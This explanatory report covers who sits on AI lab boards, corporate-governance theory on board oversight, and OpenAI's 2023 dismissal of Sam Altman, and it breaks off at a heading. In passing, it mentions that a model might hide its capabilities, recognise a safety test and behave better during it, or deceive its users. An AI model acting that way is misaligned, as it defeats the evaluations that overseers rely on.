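# Academics and industry figures on AI lab boards: what is known about board composition and safety oversight

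## Who sits on the boards of AI labs, and what a board can decide

A board of directors has final legal authority over an organisation. The directors appoint the chief executive, can normally dismiss them, and decide the largest questions by vote. Among AI labs, the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence systems, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude) have their own boards. Google DeepMind answers to the board of Google's parent, Alphabet, and Meta's AI researchers answer to Meta's. xAI belongs to the rocket company SpaceX, whose board oversees both the rocket and AI businesses.

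Directors of AI labs can face a decision that directors elsewhere rarely do, which is whether to hold back a product because it might help someone break into computer networks or because its makers cannot be sure of controlling it. Most of the directors come from business. A few labs have added professors, former officials or safety researchers, and Anthropic lets a group of people who own no shares in the company choose most of its board. The hope is that people with other careers and less money at stake will be more willing to slow a company down. No study has measured whether such a mix makes an AI lab safer, so the only evidence comes from the labs' short histories and from boards in other industries.

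### Boards, managers, safety teams and advisers

Most directors have other jobs. They meet several times a year, read papers that the company's executives prepare, and vote. The executives run the business between meetings. Under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic and many other American companies are incorporated, executives work under the board's direction. In practice, the board chooses the executives and leaves nearly every other decision to them.

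A lab's internal safety team is made up of employees who test models for dangerous abilities, write up what they find and propose safeguards. They usually know far more about a model than any director, but they report to executives, who can overrule them and who set their budget. An advisory panel is a group of outsiders whose advice the company can take or ignore, and the company can also disband the panel. A board observer has a role between that of a panel member and a director, and may attend board meetings but not vote.

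Some bodies do not fit into just one of these categories. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a small group of trustees who advise the company's leaders on major decisions, especially those about AI's risks (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). An advisory panel would do only that, but the trustees also hold a special class of stock that lets them elect directors, which gives them their leverage.

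### Which safety decisions reach a board

Staff make most safety decisions without any director hearing of them, including which tests to run, which requests a chatbot should refuse, and how closely to watch an unreleased model. Some decisions go to the board because a written rule requires it. Without such a rule, a decision reaches the board only if the chief executive chooses to bring it or a director learns of a problem and asks.

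The most familiar of these decisions is whether to release a model. A board, or a committee it appoints, can approve a new model, delay it, or allow it only with added safeguards, such as a filter that blocks help with hacking or a limit on who may use it. At OpenAI, a board committee can halt a release. Pausing training is a bigger step and comes earlier. It leaves expensive computers idle while rivals continue, but a capable model can do damage inside a company before its release, so a board that reviews only releases may act too late. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined OpenAI's nonprofit board in September 2026, mentioned slowing development in passing as one of the steps that developers can take on their own (Christiano, 2026, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*).

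Anthropic has to give its trust advance notice of certain actions, including transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a close reading of the company's charter on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) presumes that the notice is meant to let the trust stop the transfer through its directors.

A board's other powers depend on its power to replace the chief executive. If it orders a delay and cannot dismiss a chief executive who ignores the order, it cannot enforce it. Founders of technology companies often hold shares with extra votes, which they can use to punish a board that moves against them. Even so, boards in such companies typically keep the formal authority to remove a chief executive, according to the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*. SpaceX's directors can refuse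 Musk's requests, but they appear to lack this authority. Fortune (2026) reported that only a vote of the company's Class B shares, which Musk controls, can remove him as chief executive, as chairman or from the board.

### Duties, shares and independence

A director owes the organisation a fiduciary duty, the legal duty to act loyally and carefully for it or for its stated purpose. In an ordinary company, this mostly means serving the shareholders' interests. A director who wants to delay a lucrative model can often justify the delay by citing the risk of lawsuits, lost customers or a damaged reputation, but the justification must ultimately concern the company's value.

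Directors have more discretion in a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Both Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are PBCs. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document with which it offered shares to the public, its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

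The public benefit corporation (PBC) form changes less than its name suggests. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which explains why the company also wanted a trust, conceded that the form lets directors weigh the public interest but gives them no incentive to do so and does not make them answerable to the public. Directors who want to favour safety therefore have legal cover, but there is little pressure on those who do not.

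The incentives of the people who oversee a lab depend partly on whether they hold equity, meaning shares or rights to shares in the company. Anthropic's trustees hold none and take no part of the profits, as Anthropic stated when Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined them. The nonprofit that controls OpenAI, the OpenAI Foundation, is also one of the company's largest shareholders. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC, when the two took their present form in October 2025, a stake worth about $130 billion. So even a Foundation director who owns no shares oversees a charity whose wealth depends on the company's value. OpenAI presents this as a way of aligning the two, but it also means that a long delay to a profitable model would cost the charity money.

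An independent director is not an employee and has no tie that would compromise their judgement. On Nasdaq, the exchange that both SpaceX and Anthropic chose, the board itself decides which of its members qualify. In June 2026 SpaceX elected Roelof Botha as an independent director, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Picks Sequoia’s Roelof Botha to Board Days After IPO* (2026). Botha was PayPal's chief financial officer when Musk was its chief executive, and since 2003 he has worked at Sequoia Capital, a venture firm that invested in SpaceX. His election shows that "independent" can mean little more than "not on the payroll", though it doesn't show that he would go along with Musk. Nasdaq normally requires a majority of independent directors, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which one person or group holds more than half the votes for directors. SpaceX and Anthropic both count as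 controlled companies.

### A professor, a person without shares, a safety expert

An academic director is a director whose main job is at a university or research institute. People who argue for academics on lab boards often have in mind someone who works at a university, owns no shares and understands AI safety. These are separate traits, and some people now around the labs have one or two of them without the rest.

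Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard professor, joined Anthropic's trust in October 2026 and, like every trustee, holds no equity. But Stubbs is known for work in astrophysics that helped show the expansion of the universe is accelerating. Kahn reported that Stubbs uses AI tools in research every day and has written about the difficulty of reproducing results that AI helped to produce. That experience as a user does not amount to knowing how to tell whether a model is hiding its capabilities.

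Christiano's background is nearly the opposite. According to the OpenAI Foundation's announcement, the new director led alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue what people intend) at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and advises the US government's centre for testing AI models. The announcement mentions no university post. Christiano now helps to oversee a former employer, and former employees of start-ups often keep shares. Neither the announcement nor Christiano's own statement makes clear whether Christiano has any. In the statement, Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic, irreversible loss of control over AI within three years at 15%.

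Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a former AI safety researcher, has both technical knowledge and a founder's stake. Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank and sits on Anthropic's trust, has no stake and no background in machine learning. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, had trustees like Fontaine in mind when concluding in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The claim that "independent academics" improve oversight therefore combines several claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

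### The boards in late 2026

OpenAI has two boards, one for the Foundation and one for the Group. OpenAI's page names eight Foundation directors. The Foundation added two bank chiefs, David Vélez and Robin Vince, in July 2026, and Christiano became the eleventh director in September. All Foundation directors are also voting members of the Group's board, except Christiano and Zico Kolter, who attend as observers. Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, according to *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026), a TechCrunch story reprinted by Ammon News.

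For Anthropic, loops worked out who held each of the seven board seats in early October 2026, and *Anthropic*, Palazzolo's organisation chart for the news site The Information, gives most of their occupations. Wang reported for Reuters that SpaceX had nine directors in April, before Botha joined. Reuters' *Factbox*, from May, describes the SpaceX board's ties to Tesla, Google, PayPal and venture firms that have financed several of Musk's companies.

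| Board | Members and main occupation | Serving academics | Who controls the votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Foundation (September 2026) | Bret Taylor, chair (co-founder of the AI company Sierra); Sam Altman (chief executive of OpenAI); Adam D'Angelo (chief executive of Quora); Sue Desmond-Hellmann (physician, former head of the Gates Foundation); Zico Kolter (professor); Paul Nakasone (retired US Army general); Adebayo Ogunlesi (infrastructure investor); Nicole Seligman (lawyer, former Sony executive); David Vélez (chief executive of Nubank); Robin Vince (chief executive of BNY); Paul Christiano (AI safety researcher) | 1 | The directors themselves; a nonprofit has no shareholders |
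| OpenAI Group PBC (September 2026) | The same people without Kolter and Christiano, who observe | 0 | The Foundation, which appoints every director and can replace them at any time |
| Anthropic (October 2026) | Dario Amodei (chief executive); Daniela Amodei (president); Yasmin Razavi (investor, Spark Capital); Reed Hastings (co-founder of Netflix); Chris Liddell (former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors); Vas Narasimhan (chief executive of Novartis); one seat vacant | 0 | The trust, for a majority of the seats; the founders, for most other votes once the company is listed |
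| SpaceX, owner of xAI (June 2026) | Elon Musk, chair (chief executive); Roelof Botha (investor, Sequoia Capital); others mainly from Musk's business circle and venture capital | None known | Musk |

Meta and Alphabet are older companies with AI labs inside them. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta but controls about 60% of its votes, according to the article *Elon Musk’s Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX After Its Public* (2026), so nobody stays on Meta's board for long without his support. Alphabet has gone further than the newer labs in appointing professors to its board. John Hennessy, a computer scientist and former president of Stanford, became its chair in 2018, and Frances Arnold, a Nobel-winning chemical engineer at Caltech, joined the next year, but neither made a career in AI safety.

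Few AI lab boards really mix executives, investors, outside business figures and academics. Among the newer labs, the OpenAI Foundation's board comes closest. Kolter, its only academic by a strict definition, has one of eleven votes and needs five other directors to pass anything. Nakasone would count as a second academic under a looser definition, since he took charge of a national security institute at Vanderbilt University in 2024. Kolter has no vote on the lower board, which governs the company itself. Anthropic is similar. Its one serving professor, Stubbs, sits on the trust above the company's board, and the directors the trust has chosen come from streaming video, corporate finance and pharmaceuticals.

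At OpenAI, nine of the eleven Foundation directors also vote on the Group's board. Inside Philanthropy reported that this overlap troubles AI watchdog groups, since the charity is supposed to hold the company to its mission. The small number of directors also makes it hard to learn from the labs' record. If OpenAI's board handles a dangerous model well or badly, nobody will be able to tell whether having an academic made the difference or Zico Kolter himself did.

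The formal allocation of board seats can also mislead, because a seat may be vacant. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the trust had become a majority, with four of seven seats. One of the four, Jay Kreps, the chief executive of the software company Confluent, resigned in May. loops found that the trust had not filled his seat by 7 October, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three others. If they split evenly, the chief executive breaks the tie.

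## How a board's membership could change safety decisions

Counting seats shows who could win a vote on a dangerous model, but not whether the directors would hold that vote or how much they would know when they did. Both depend on what managers tell the board and what directors do with that information. Economists have studied the relationship between managers and directors for decades, mostly with ordinary companies in mind. Their theory gives a good reason to put outsiders on a board, but also a reason to fear that a tougher board will know less.

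### Why outsiders would check on managers

*Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) is the classic account of how a board checks managers. The people who run a large company usually own little of it, so others bear most of the losses from their mistakes. Fama and Jensen divided any decision into four steps: proposing it, approving it, carrying it out, and checking the results and rewarding or punishing the people responsible. They argued that managers should propose and carry out decisions because they know the business best. Other people should approve and check those decisions, with a board at the top that can hire, fire and pay the top managers. At an AI lab, this would mean that the executives who want to release a model could not approve the release alone.

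Fama and Jensen expected several top managers to sit on a corporate board alongside outsiders and to be its most influential members, because managers have detailed knowledge that is hard to pass on. The outside directors settle disagreements among the managers and handle tasks in which managers have an obvious conflict of interest, such as setting executives' pay. They would be well suited to settling a dispute between a lab's head of safety and its head of product over a release date, but they could do so only if someone brought it to the board.

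An outside director's fee is often small next to the income from their main job, but Fama and Jensen argued that concern for their reputation gives them a reason to challenge a chief executive. Most outside directors have careers in other organisations, and a board seat lets them show that they are good at overseeing people. A failure during their tenure damages the reputation they built elsewhere. The argument also applies to professors, whose standing depends on the opinion of other researchers. An AI safety researcher who approved a model without careful review would lose the respect of close colleagues if it then did serious harm. But a director who hopes for more board seats, or for continued access to unreleased models, may benefit more from being known as easy to work with.

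The theory fits some AI labs badly. In Fama and Jensen's account, directors' reputations suffer most when a company's controls fail so badly that an outsider buys the company and replaces its managers. An outsider can't do that to SpaceX without Musk's agreement, and the nonprofit above OpenAI has no shares to buy.

The other problem is that the theory concerns managers who waste shareholders' money, whereas a dangerous model might enrich shareholders while harming people outside the company. McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, described AI safety as this kind of problem, in which one company's mistake could threaten everyone. A director who is independent of the managers and loyal to the shareholders could still see no reason to stop the release of such a model.

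### What a chief executive tells a tough board

A board relies on the chief executive for much of the information it needs to monitor them. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) presents a mathematical model of this problem, in which the board both advises and monitors the chief executive. A chief executive who shares information gets better advice, but the same information helps the board notice and overrule decisions that suit the chief executive better than the company. An independent board monitors harder than a friendly one, so the chief executive has more to lose by sharing information with it. Beyond some level of board independence, the chief executive withholds information, and the board then advises and monitors badly. Adams and Ferreira concluded that a board friendly to management can therefore be the better choice.

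Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chief executive values good advice about a release at 10 points and keeping control of the decision at 100. If telling a friendly board about a worrying test result raises the chance of being overruled by 5 percentage points, the expected loss is 5 points, so the chief executive tells them. If telling an independent board raises that chance by 20 percentage points, the expected loss is 20 points, so the chief executive says nothing, even though the model is just as dangerous.

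The result holds only to the extent that the chief executive controls what the board hears. Rules that force disclosure weaken it, as does a safety team that reports directly to the board. Some evidence also supports a less pessimistic reading of the theory. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Board Independence Can Affect Employee Safety and Health* (2024) describes companies that improved workplace safety after a 2003 US rule change made their boards more independent. But American employers must generally record serious injuries by law, while a chief executive has far more freedom over how to present the results of a test for whether a model can deceive its users.

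It can be hard to establish, even afterwards, whether information was withheld from a board. OpenAI's directors said they removed Sam Altman in November 2023 for a lack of candour (Caputo, 2024, *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*), and people still argue about whether they were right.

Adams and Ferreira also compared the usual single board with systems, such as Germany's, that have separate management and supervisory boards. Separating advice from oversight might ease the problem, since a chief executive could then take a difficulty to advisers who cannot punish them for it. Anthropic's trust combines the two roles, so a chief executive who asks the trustees for advice is also informing people with power over the board.

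### Four conditions, and what happens when one fails

To stop a dangerous release, a board must meet four conditions of oversight. It must learn of the problem, understand it, be willing to act, and be able to enforce its decision. Suppose a lab's testers find that a new model can break into hospital networks. The board fails the first condition if the safety team never passes the finding on, and the second if the directors see it but mistake it for a routine bug. It fails the third if they understand the danger but approve the release because a rival has just launched something similar, and the fourth if they order a delay but the chief executive, the investors or the staff force them to reverse it.

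Because the board must meet every condition, the chances multiply. The figures below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them at any lab. Each is the chance that the board meets a condition, given that it has met the earlier ones.

| Illustrative board | Learns | Understands | Willing to act | Power holds | Serious problem stopped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 16.8% |
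| An expert joins | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 25.2% |
| An expert joins and the chief executive shares much less | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.0% |
| No expert, but better reporting to the board | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 26.9% |

The starting board does reasonably well on every condition but misses five problems out of six. Adding an expert raises its success rate by half. If the chief executive responds by telling the board about only one problem in ten, the success rate falls to about 5%, lower than before the expert joined. The expert improves the success rate only if the board still hears about more than one problem in three. In the last row, the board has no expert but does slightly better than with one, only because it hears about more problems.

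The calculation leaves out false alarms. A board that halts safe models costs the lab money and keeps useful products from people, and it may also use up the authority it needs when a real danger comes. The calculation also treats all serious problems alike, though a chief executive might try hardest to hide the worst ones, and those might also be the most likely to leak.

### What an academic adds

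An academic from the right field can contribute most by helping the board understand safety tests. A professor of machine learning can ask whether the testers tried hard enough to draw out a dangerous ability, or whether the model might have recognised the test and behaved better as a result.

A professor from a field other than AI may still know how to get a second opinion. Fama and Jensen noted that the trustees of private universities are mostly donors and have no special knowledge of research, so they rely on reports from faculty committees and on outside peer reviews. A director from almost any science will have spent years reviewing other people's work and having their own reviewed, and can insist that someone outside the company check a result before the board votes on it.

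There is a decent case that academics are more willing to oppose a lab's chief executive, but it is easy to overstate. A professor with a permanent post does not need the director's fee and still has a job after voting against the chief executive. Owning no shares may also help, though that is not specific to academics. But AI research is expensive, and much of the money and computing power comes from the industry. A professor may have a grant from the lab or one of its rivals, may need access to its models for research, and may have students who hope to work there. None of these ties would appear in a list of shareholdings. A retired general or a bank chief may depend less on the AI industry than a computer scientist does.

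Appointing an academic could make a board more or less likely to learn of safety problems. An academic who knows the field knows what to ask for, and a chief executive finds it harder to leave out a test result when a director has asked about that test by name. Former students and co-authors inside the lab may also mention things that never reach the board papers. But the academic reads the same briefings as the other directors, and by Adams and Ferreira's reasoning, the chief executive may put less in those briefings once the academic joins. An academic who also teaches and runs a research group can't spend weeks inside the company looking for what the briefings left out.

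A board's power to enforce a decision comes from its charter, its votes, and whether staff and investors will tolerate the decision. Having academics as members does not provide that power, and their lack of operating experience may do real harm. A professor who has never run a company may not foresee how a chief executive, a large investor and several hundred worried employees will react to an order to stop, and may give the order before lining up a replacement chief executive or explaining the reasons to anyone.

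A board that tries and fails to remove a chief executive can end up weaker. A paper described by Fortune (2026) argues that this happened at OpenAI, where the directors who cared most about safety lost their seats after such an attempt. The paper concludes that the attempt made OpenAI less safe overall. This is hard to establish from one case, because nobody knows what the company would have done if the directors had not acted. An academic director's main source of power may be the threat to resign and explain why in public, which they can carry out only once.

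### Who picks the academic

All of this assumes that the academic wants to find problems, which depends partly on who made the appointment. In *Co-opted Boards*, Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014) tested whether directors go easy on a chief executive who helped appoint them. They called directors "co-opted" if they joined after the chief executive took office, whether or not the rules counted them as independent. Their data covered companies in the S&P 1500, an index of American firms of all sizes, from 1996 to 2010. On average, 69% of directors were independent and 47% were co-opted.

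Boards are normally more likely to dismiss a chief executive after the company's shares have done badly. This link was about two-thirds weaker on boards where the share of co-opted directors, meaning those who joined after the chief executive, was one standard deviation above average (roughly 79% instead of 47%). Chief executives with more co-opted directors also earned more. The share of independent directors, which companies like to publish, explained very little about how well boards monitored the chief executive. Independent directors who joined after the chief executive were associated with weak monitoring, and those who were there first with strong monitoring. The longer chief executives stay, the more of these earlier independent directors they replace with new ones, while the overall proportion of independent directors hardly changes.

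Coles and colleagues could not tell directly whether a board had forced someone out, so they counted any chief executive who left before the age of 60 as dismissed. Companies with many co-opted directors may also differ from others in ways not captured in the data. To address this second problem, they used a 2002 change in stock exchange rules that required most companies to have a majority of independent directors. Companies that fell short had to add some, and since those directors joined under a sitting chief executive, the co-opted share rose for a reason unrelated to how the company was doing. The effects on dismissals and pay were in the same direction as before, but the result for dismissals was statistically much weaker.

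In a survey of research on boards, Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach warned that the results of many studies reflect how companies choose directors as much as what those directors then do. Comparisons of AI labs face the same problem, since a lab that invites a safety researcher onto its board may already have been more cautious.

Later research is mixed. *Two Decades of Board Co-Option Research* (Hasan and Miah, 2025) reviewed 30 studies, some of which linked co-opted directors to misstated accounts and corporate misconduct. Others found that companies with more co-opted directors spend more on research and development, perhaps because a friendly board protects the chief executive from pressure for quick profits. At an AI lab, that protection could help safety if the chief executive wants to delay a model and investors want it released quickly. The findings from Coles and colleagues don't concern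 safety, but they suggest checking how directors got their seats, not just whether they are called "independent".

A chief executive who wants a professor on the board has hundreds of qualified people to choose from. Their views range from thinking AI could kill everyone to thinking such talk is silly, and some enjoy arguing while others avoid it. Even a chief executive with no bad intent can end up choosing someone agreeable, because people tend to invite those they know and like. That director might well improve the board's understanding without making it more willing to act.

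Coles and colleagues count directors as co-opted if they joined the board after the CEO took office. This rule can't distinguish between outside directors at companies whose founders still run them. Dario Amodei has led Anthropic since it began, so every outside director there counts as co-opted, including those elected by the trust. For labs, it is more useful to know who proposed each director, who had to agree to the appointment, and who can remove the director.

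One alternative McDonnell and Rozenshtein considered is a board that chooses its own successors, as nonprofit boards usually do. This protects it from impatient shareholders. Foundation-owned companies, which are common in Denmark, offer some evidence that this can work. According to McDonnell and Rozenshtein, they generally do as well financially as other companies, often with somewhat less risk, and the scarcer evidence on their social conduct is also favourable. But if a self-selecting board becomes incompetent, serves its own interests or misreads its mission, nobody may have the power to replace it. A cautious board also achieves less if competitors don't slow down.

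McDonnell and Rozenshtein also considered directors chosen by employees, AI safety organisations or the government. They favoured giving the government one or a few seats, but not a majority. These directors would affect the four conditions differently. A director elected by employees would probably hear more from them, though employees who own shares have their own reasons to dislike a delay. A safety organisation would presumably choose someone willing to act. A government appointee could tell regulators what is happening inside a lab, which they counted as an advantage, but a chief executive who knows that may tell the whole board less.

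### Protecting the people who inform the board

Even well-chosen directors need people inside the company to tell them about problems. Caputo looked at how this worked at OpenAI in 2024. A Preparedness Team tested models for dangerous abilities and reported to a Safety Advisory Group, which decided whether to send a case to the company's leaders and the board. The chief executive appointed the group's members after consulting the board. Membership rotated every year, and the published framework gave members no protection from dismissal. If the team saw a danger and the group disagreed, the group could recommend doing nothing. So the board relied on the chief executive's appointees for the information it needed to oversee the chief executive.

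Caputo proposed modeling labs' safety groups on independent US government agencies such as the Federal Reserve. The Fed's governors serve staggered 14-year terms, the president can dismiss them only for a good reason, and the bank funds itself with interest on government securities. At a lab, the board would approve appointments to the safety groups, whose members would be protected against removal and report directly to the board. The lab would also set aside money for their work that does not depend on its growth. Fama and Jensen had written four decades earlier that top managers should lose their jobs only with the board's consent, so that other managers can't punish them for giving the board information.

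This gives the board a source of information that the chief executive does not control, so it is a more direct remedy than a new director for the weakness that Adams and Ferreira identified. It belongs in the last row of the table. It also helps an academic director, whose ability to understand test reports is of little use unless the board receives them.

The proposal has drawbacks, several of which Caputo admitted. Protected safety teams slow decisions down, and money spent on them can't go towards AI's benefits. Caputo also thought that labs would still need outside regulation, and that the 2023 fight at OpenAI had shown that institutions alone might not be enough. The theory of friendly boards also implies that engineers who expect a protected safety team to hold up their work have a reason to tell that team less, just as a chief executive has a reason to tell a tough board less. Another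 drawback is that job protection would cover incompetent and overcautious staff too.

The agencies' leaders have since lost much of their protection from dismissal. In June 2026 the Supreme Court, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, overruled a 1935 precedent that had let Congress provide it. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* concluded that the decision ends this protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission and probably for those of similar bodies. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reported, however, that the Court let Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, stay in her job while her case continues.

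The ruling concerns a president's powers under the Constitution, so it does not stop a private company from promising its safety staff the same security in their contracts. A company's promise is easier to undo, though, because the board or whoever controls the votes can often rewrite the rules behind it. The decision matters more for the outside regulation that Caputo wanted alongside the labs' own rules. If Congress created a commission to oversee AI labs, a president could probably dismiss any member who delayed a model the White House wanted released. A Lawfare article published the month after the ruling counted it among the important developments in AI governance.

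## OpenAI's board from its founding to November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, its chief executive. Within five days they agreed to take him back, and three of the four who voted to remove him lost their seats. Much of the evidence about why they dismissed him comes from *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, accused Altman and others of turning a charity into a business for their own benefit. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, and many of the people involved in the dismissal testified under oath. They were recalling events from more than two years earlier, and several had a financial or reputational interest in how the dismissal was explained.

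### How the outside directors lost their majority

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, with Altman and Musk as co-chairs. Musk left the board in February 2018, after the other founders had refused to give him control of a planned for-profit company. They created one without him in March 2019. Investors and employees could own stakes in it, but the nonprofit's board controlled it. OpenAI (2019) announced two rules to limit the influence of money on the board. Only a minority of directors could hold a stake at one time, and only directors without a stake could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the nonprofit's mission, for example over payouts. Investors and employees also signed agreements accepting that the mission came first, even if they lost money.

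The board had eight members at that point. Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, all co-founders, worked for the company. The five outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley, Holden Karnofsky, Reid Hoffman and Shivon Zilis. By November 2023 Karnofsky, Hoffman and Zilis had left, and the only newcomer was Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

| Director in November 2023 | Main occupation | Part in the dismissal | After Altman's return |
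| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | Lost his job and seat | Chief executive again; back on the board after a review |
| Greg Brockman | President of OpenAI and chair of the board | Lost his seat, then resigned from OpenAI | President again |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist of OpenAI | Voted for it | Left the board |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | Voted for it | Stayed on the board |
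| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | Voted for it | Left the board |
| Helen Toner | Researcher and director of strategy at the Georgetown centre | Voted for it | Left the board |

When the board had eight members, its five outsiders could outvote the managers. On the six-member board that removed Altman, the three outsiders needed a manager's vote, and Sutskever gave them his. The board therefore acted when outsiders made up a smaller share of it. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, a partial record of his sworn questioning in October 2025, Sutskever had considered Altman's removal for at least a year but thought it impossible until several directors left in quick succession and the majority was no longer "obviously friendly" to Altman. Coles and colleagues found something similar in ordinary companies, where the number of independent directors was a poor predictor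 of how hard a board monitored its chief executive.

The two sides did not divide by who held equity either. Sutskever held equity in OpenAI and testified that he was not worried about losing it, though his lawyer stopped him from saying how much he had. Altman had told the US Senate six months before the dismissal that he held none. During the crisis, Fortune (2023) reported that no director could have a financial interest in OpenAI, but the 2019 rule allowed a minority to have one. Since Sutskever voted, the board presumably did not treat the dismissal as a decision reserved for directors without a stake.

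Toner, a policy researcher rather than a professor, was the closest the board had to an academic director. In October 2023 she published an article that, as Sutskever remembered it, criticised OpenAI and praised its rival Anthropic. He considered this close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, discussed her possible departure with Altman, and at one point supported it. Any lab that appoints an AI policy researcher is likely to face this conflict, because universities pay such researchers to publish frank judgements about AI companies, while fellow directors expect them to keep criticism private.

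### What the directors say they were not told

The best-known complaint concerns OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial live for The Verge, reported Toner's testimony that she learned of the release from screenshots on Twitter. She was not surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little, and she concluded that Altman had no interest in helping it do its job. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reported that she had said the same in public two years before the trial, so she did not invent the story for it. Zilis testified that the entire board had voiced "extreme concern" about the lack of notice. Her testimony calls for caution because she is the mother of four of Musk's children, but it matches Toner's on this point.

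Three OpenAI executives sat on the board at the time, and they presumably knew about the launch. Fama and Jensen valued managers as directors for their detailed knowledge, but that knowledge helps outside directors only if the managers share it.

Other complaints were about safety reviews. OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, had a joint committee that reviewed new models and features before release. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, describes Altman telling the board in winter 2022 that the committee had approved three controversial enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that the release of GPT-4 in India was another warning sign for the directors. If these accounts are right, they are more serious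 than the ChatGPT story, because a director who has been told that a safety committee approved a product has less reason to ask about it than one who has been told nothing.

The most specific allegation concerned GPT-4 Turbo. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman told her the company's lawyers had cleared the model to skip the internal safety review. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she said no (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, a senior company lawyer, and found that his account differed from Altman's.

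Sutskever passed this allegation to McCauley, Toner and D'Angelo in a 52-page memo that they had requested. He opened it by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Most or all of the screenshots in it came from Murati. When OpenAI's lawyer questioned him about the GPT-4 Turbo episode, Sutskever said he did not know whether the model had gone through the review, or whether Altman had been for or against it. He had never asked Kwon. The directors therefore had a serious claim about a safety process, but only third-hand, and Sutskever remembered no discussion among them about interviewing the people named in the memo.

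McCauley joined the board in November 2018, cautiously optimistic that its structure could resist pressure from investors, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra. That structure depended on managers keeping the board informed, and by 2023 the directors were unsure they could believe what Altman told them. McCauley testified about growing doubts that the nonprofit's board was really overseeing the company, just as the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. According to Lopatto (2026), she also said that employees had begun to copy Altman's dishonesty.

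### Murati, the outside review and Altman's reply

Murati did much to persuade the directors, but she did not describe her own worries as mainly about safety. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) reports her testimony that they were "completely management related". She said Altman told different people opposite things and undermined her in a hard job. In September 2022, she had given him a list of complaints about constant panic, shifting priorities and a drive for $100 million in revenue. It is hard to separate management from safety here, though, because a chief executive who misreports what the lawyers said about a safety review is managing poorly and could also cause an untested model to be released.

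The law firm WilmerHale later investigated Altman's dismissal for OpenAI's new board. It interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings. WilmerHale found that the old board's public statement had accurately described its reasons, and that the directors had acted within their broad discretion. But it found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and that the directors had acted quickly, without a full inquiry or giving him a chance to respond. It concluded that the decision arose from a loss of trust, not from concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development.

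Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, the two directors who commissioned the review, had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back, so they had an obvious reason to want the matter settled. Zilis complained at the trial that the public never learned what the firm had found. Sutskever, however, knew of no reason to doubt the two directors' independence. The review also endorsed the old board's statement that Altman had not been candid, which a review designed to flatter him would be unlikely to do.

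The finding about product safety can be reconciled with the directors' testimony. Toner and McCauley complained that they could not rely on Altman to tell them about a dangerous model. Neither was reported as saying that they removed him to stop a particular one. During the crisis, Murati texted Altman that the directors did not want his "hand on agi" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most intellectual work). Her text also suggests that the directors were thinking about future systems.

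Altman denied the central charge, testifying that he "was not trying to deceive the Board", according to KTVU's *Live updates*, and said he felt bad about what he called misunderstandings. He accepted that trust between him and the board had broken down, and attributed this partly to "a big difference of opinion". The testimony does not establish whether he set out to mislead the directors or was careless about what he told them, but either would have left them badly informed.

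### The five days

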